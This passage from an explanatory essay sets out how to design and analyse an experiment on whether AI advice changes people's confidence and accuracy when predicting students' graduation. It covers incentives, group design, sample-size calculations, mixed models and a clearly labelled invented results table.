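The team tells participants that half the students graduated, that the AI is right about three times out of four, and how they can earn a bonus. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can't call decisions biased unless participants had enough information to work out the best response. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only ten gave participants that much information in at least one condition.

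Telling participants the AI's accuracy makes the study less realistic, because few users know how often a chatbot is right, but it gives the team a benchmark for confidence. If the stated accuracy is 75%, someone who knows nothing about a student except the AI's answer should be 75% sure of it, so a rating of 90% would be too high.

The study team pays participants a flat fee plus a bonus, using a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting probabilities honestly, and publishes its reasons for the amounts. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on human–AI decisions and found that researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts they paid. In 41 of the papers, researchers mentioned a basic payment but no bonus.

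Participants don't learn whether their answers were right until the end. Earlier feedback would teach them about the students and the AI, and this learning would mix with the effects the team wants to measure.

### Separating facts, messages and time

The team gives everyone in the 12-fact group the same AI comments, in either one message or five, to separate the number of messages from the amount of information. All participants also see the student's full record, so the AI comments only on facts already on the screen.

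*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used a similar approach. Its five groups had identical task content, but their AI support ranged from none to a recommendation with further material to explore. One group's extra material combined explanations with signs of uncertainty, so comparing that group with the one given a plain recommendation couldn't separate the effects of the two. The team avoids this problem by leaving any statement of certainty out of the AI's messages.

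Prewritten messages also avoid a problem with live chatbots, whose stated confidence may change during a conversation. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested whether models' confidence responded to hints with no useful information. Their confidence changed significantly in 18 of 40 comparisons, and their stated confidence could rise just because the conversation was longer. Users who became more confident after five messages from such a model might only be copying the confidence it expressed.

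Every group spends the same minimum time on each student, because otherwise people with five messages would have a longer session and might be more tired by the end. The group without AI has a side panel that repeats instructions they have already read, and the panel disappears before the last ten students. Liu and colleagues did something similar so that both of their groups lost part of the screen before the final test.

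### First answers and later starts

Each participant's answers about the first ten students provide a baseline. To see how advice changes a particular judgement, the team also needs the participant's answer before the advice appears. Asking for that answer can anchor people to their own view or, as Spillner and colleagues found, make them more open to the AI's.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may even change the effect of extra information. In the same experiment, people who answered first trusted the AI slightly more with explanations than without (3.34 compared with 3.20 out of five), while people who saw the advice immediately trusted it slightly less with explanations (3.09 compared with 3.25).

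The team therefore asks a random half of each group for a first answer and compares the two halves. In that half, people without AI also answer twice, because a second look could change their confidence even without advice. Everyone rates their confidence in their final answer. Kokje and colleagues asked for confidence only when the AI had contradicted a first answer, so they couldn't compare this with confidence after immediate advice.

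The late-start group shows the effect of using the AI on many cases. Suppose average confidence on students 21–30 is 67% without AI, 76% for people who have just started using it and 74% for people who have used it since student 11. Using the AI on the ten earlier students would then have lowered confidence by 2 percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with how people change over repeated use. They recommend comparing people who always have the tool with people who never have it, people who start at different times and people who lose it at different times.

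- The immediate effect of the AI is 76 − 67 = +9 points.
- The effect of earlier use, which Wang and Baiocchi call habituation, is 74 − 76 = −2 points.
- The total effect is 74 − 67 = +7 points.

In this example, longer use of AI lowers confidence, but people with AI are still more confident than people without it. A study that compared only people without AI and those who used it longest would miss the fall.

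### Correcting for drift

The last ten students show what happens when people no longer have the AI. Suppose average confidence starts at 70% in both groups and falls to 64% for people who had AI and 65% for people who never did.

| | First ten students | Last ten students | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI in between | 70% | 64% | −6 |
| Never had AI | 70% | 65% | −5 |
| Effect of having had AI | | | −1 |

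People who never had AI lost five points, and the others would presumably have lost the same amount without it. The AI's effect is therefore −6 − (−5), or −1 point, not −6. This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI, which is why random assignment and equal session times matter.

The two groups rarely start with exactly the same average confidence. If one starts higher by chance, its average will tend to fall back towards the other's, so subtracting the starting values can overcorrect. The team can instead include each person's early confidence in a statistical model, which estimates how strongly early confidence predicts later confidence.

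### How many people the study needs

The smallest effect worth detecting determines the sample size. Suppose the team wants to find a difference of five points between two groups, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251

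The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Six groups of 251 make 1,506 people. If the opening checks exclude 12%, the share excluded in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the team must recruit about 1,710. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many people.

With 251 people in each group and the same standard deviation for changes in confidence, the drift-corrected effect of −1 would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true effect could be a fall of four points or a rise of two. By the same formula, a study with 58 people per group, the average in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, could reliably detect only differences in confidence of about ten points or more.

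Repeated ratings reduce the number of people needed, but by less than one might expect, because some people are generally sure and others generally doubtful. If each person rates *m* cases and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the team can multiply the sample size by:

[1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m

With 20 ratings from each person and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the factor is 0.525, so 132 people per group would be enough. Doubling the ratings to 40 would reduce that by only three people per group. A team that treated all 20 ratings as independent would think it needed 13 people per group, and would often mistake chance differences for effects.

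Two things justify keeping a sample size of 251. Each person sees only five pieces of wrong advice, and the factor for five ratings is 0.6, which raises the requirement from 132 to 151. Participants also rate their satisfaction only once, so repeated trials don't reduce the sample size needed for that measure.

Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating a study before running it. Researchers can generate artificial participants with realistic differences, run the planned analysis on the simulated data, and check how often it detects an effect of the chosen size.

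### Analysing the answers

Some students' records are easier to judge than others, just as some people are more confident than others. A mixed model accounts for both. For the four main AI groups, the team could use:

Cᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Fᵢ + β₂Mᵢ + β₃FᵢMᵢ + β₄Bᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Cᵢⱼ is person *i*'s confidence about student *j*. F is ½ for people who see 12 facts and −½ for people who see four, and M is ½ for five messages and −½ for one. B is the person's average confidence on the first ten students, *u* is the person's remaining tendency to be more or less confident, *v* is the effect of the particular record, and *e* is the residual.

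β₁ is then the average effect of more facts, and β₂ is the average effect of more messages. β₃ measures how much the effect of extra facts changes when they arrive in several messages. Testing for that change takes more people than testing either average effect alone.

Leaving out *v* can be a serious mistake. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, accuracy varied almost three times as much between face pairs as between people. The team also draws each participant's 40 records at random from a larger pool, so that the results don't depend on a few unusual cases or on which records come last.

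A second model adds whether the AI's advice was right and lets the effects of facts and messages depend on this. The team uses a similar model for accuracy and a simpler one for satisfaction, because each person rates satisfaction only once. The team chooses its main outcome and publishes its analysis plan before collecting data, because with this many groups and measures some differences will look significant by chance.

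### Reading a set of results

All the numbers in this table are invented. In each pair, the first figure is mean confidence and the second is accuracy. Satisfaction is on a scale from 0 to 100. People rate their satisfaction with how they reached their decisions, because those without AI have no tool to rate.

| Group | AI right | AI wrong | Width of 90% range | Last ten students | Satisfaction |
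|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% / 68% | 68% / 68% | 5.0 courses | 65% / 68% | 60 |
| 4 facts, one message | 76% / 84% | 72% / 48% | 5.0 courses | 65% / 67% | 68 |
| 4 facts, five messages | 75% / 84% | 70% / 48% | 5.1 courses | 64% / 67% | 62 |
| 12 facts, one message | 81% / 86% | 78% / 40% | 5.8 courses | 64% / 66% | 73 |
| 12 facts, five messages | 80% / 86% | 76% / 40% | 5.9 courses | 63% / 66% | 66 |

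The AI is right for three-quarters of the students, so people's overall accuracy is 75% with four facts and 74.5% with 12. The extra facts raise confidence by about five points without making people more accurate. When the AI is wrong, the extra facts widen the gap between confidence and accuracy from 23 points to 37.

The same facts also make people less certain of how many courses a student will pass, widening their ranges by almost one course, even though people have become surer of whether the student will graduate. To find out whether the wider ranges are an improvement, the team would check how many of them contain the true number.

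People who receive five messages instead of one are about one point less confident. With 502 people in each group, the margin of error is at most about 2.5 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. But the extra messages lower satisfaction by six or seven points. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would choose to give 12 facts in one message, even though people given 12 facts are the most easily misled.

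### What such a study would leave out

The team can score accuracy only because it knows what happened to each student. For a choice without a known right answer, such as whether to leave a job, the team couldn't tell whether a loss of confidence was justified. A participant's wrong guess also wouldn't affect the student, and people may take more care when their decisions have consequences.

A session of perhaps an hour can't show what happens over months. To study that, the team could stagger the groups' starting and stopping dates over several weeks in a real workplace. But someone without the AI might hear from colleagues that it is unreliable. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites instead of individuals in such cases, which takes many more participants.

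Prewritten advice also removes much of what makes a chatbot different from older tools, because participants can't ask their own questions, push back or notice that the system makes a particular kind of mistake. Wang and Baiocchi developed their method for tools that give a single recommendation and stay the same throughout a trial. Language models write long answers that depend on the user's questions, and they can adapt to the user over time. The team could add a group with a live model, but different people would see different information.

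Models and their users also change between studies. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, and people who have used good chatbots for a year may trust the same message more than people did before. The team should record the date, the exact messages and participants' experience with AI, then repeat the study with a more accurate AI. The team also has to keep the comparison group from using AI, which is harder now that online participants can open a chatbot in another window. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI, but this relies on participants' honesty. If many people in that group secretly use AI, the difference between the groups will shrink, and the team may wrongly conclude that AI has little effect on confidence.
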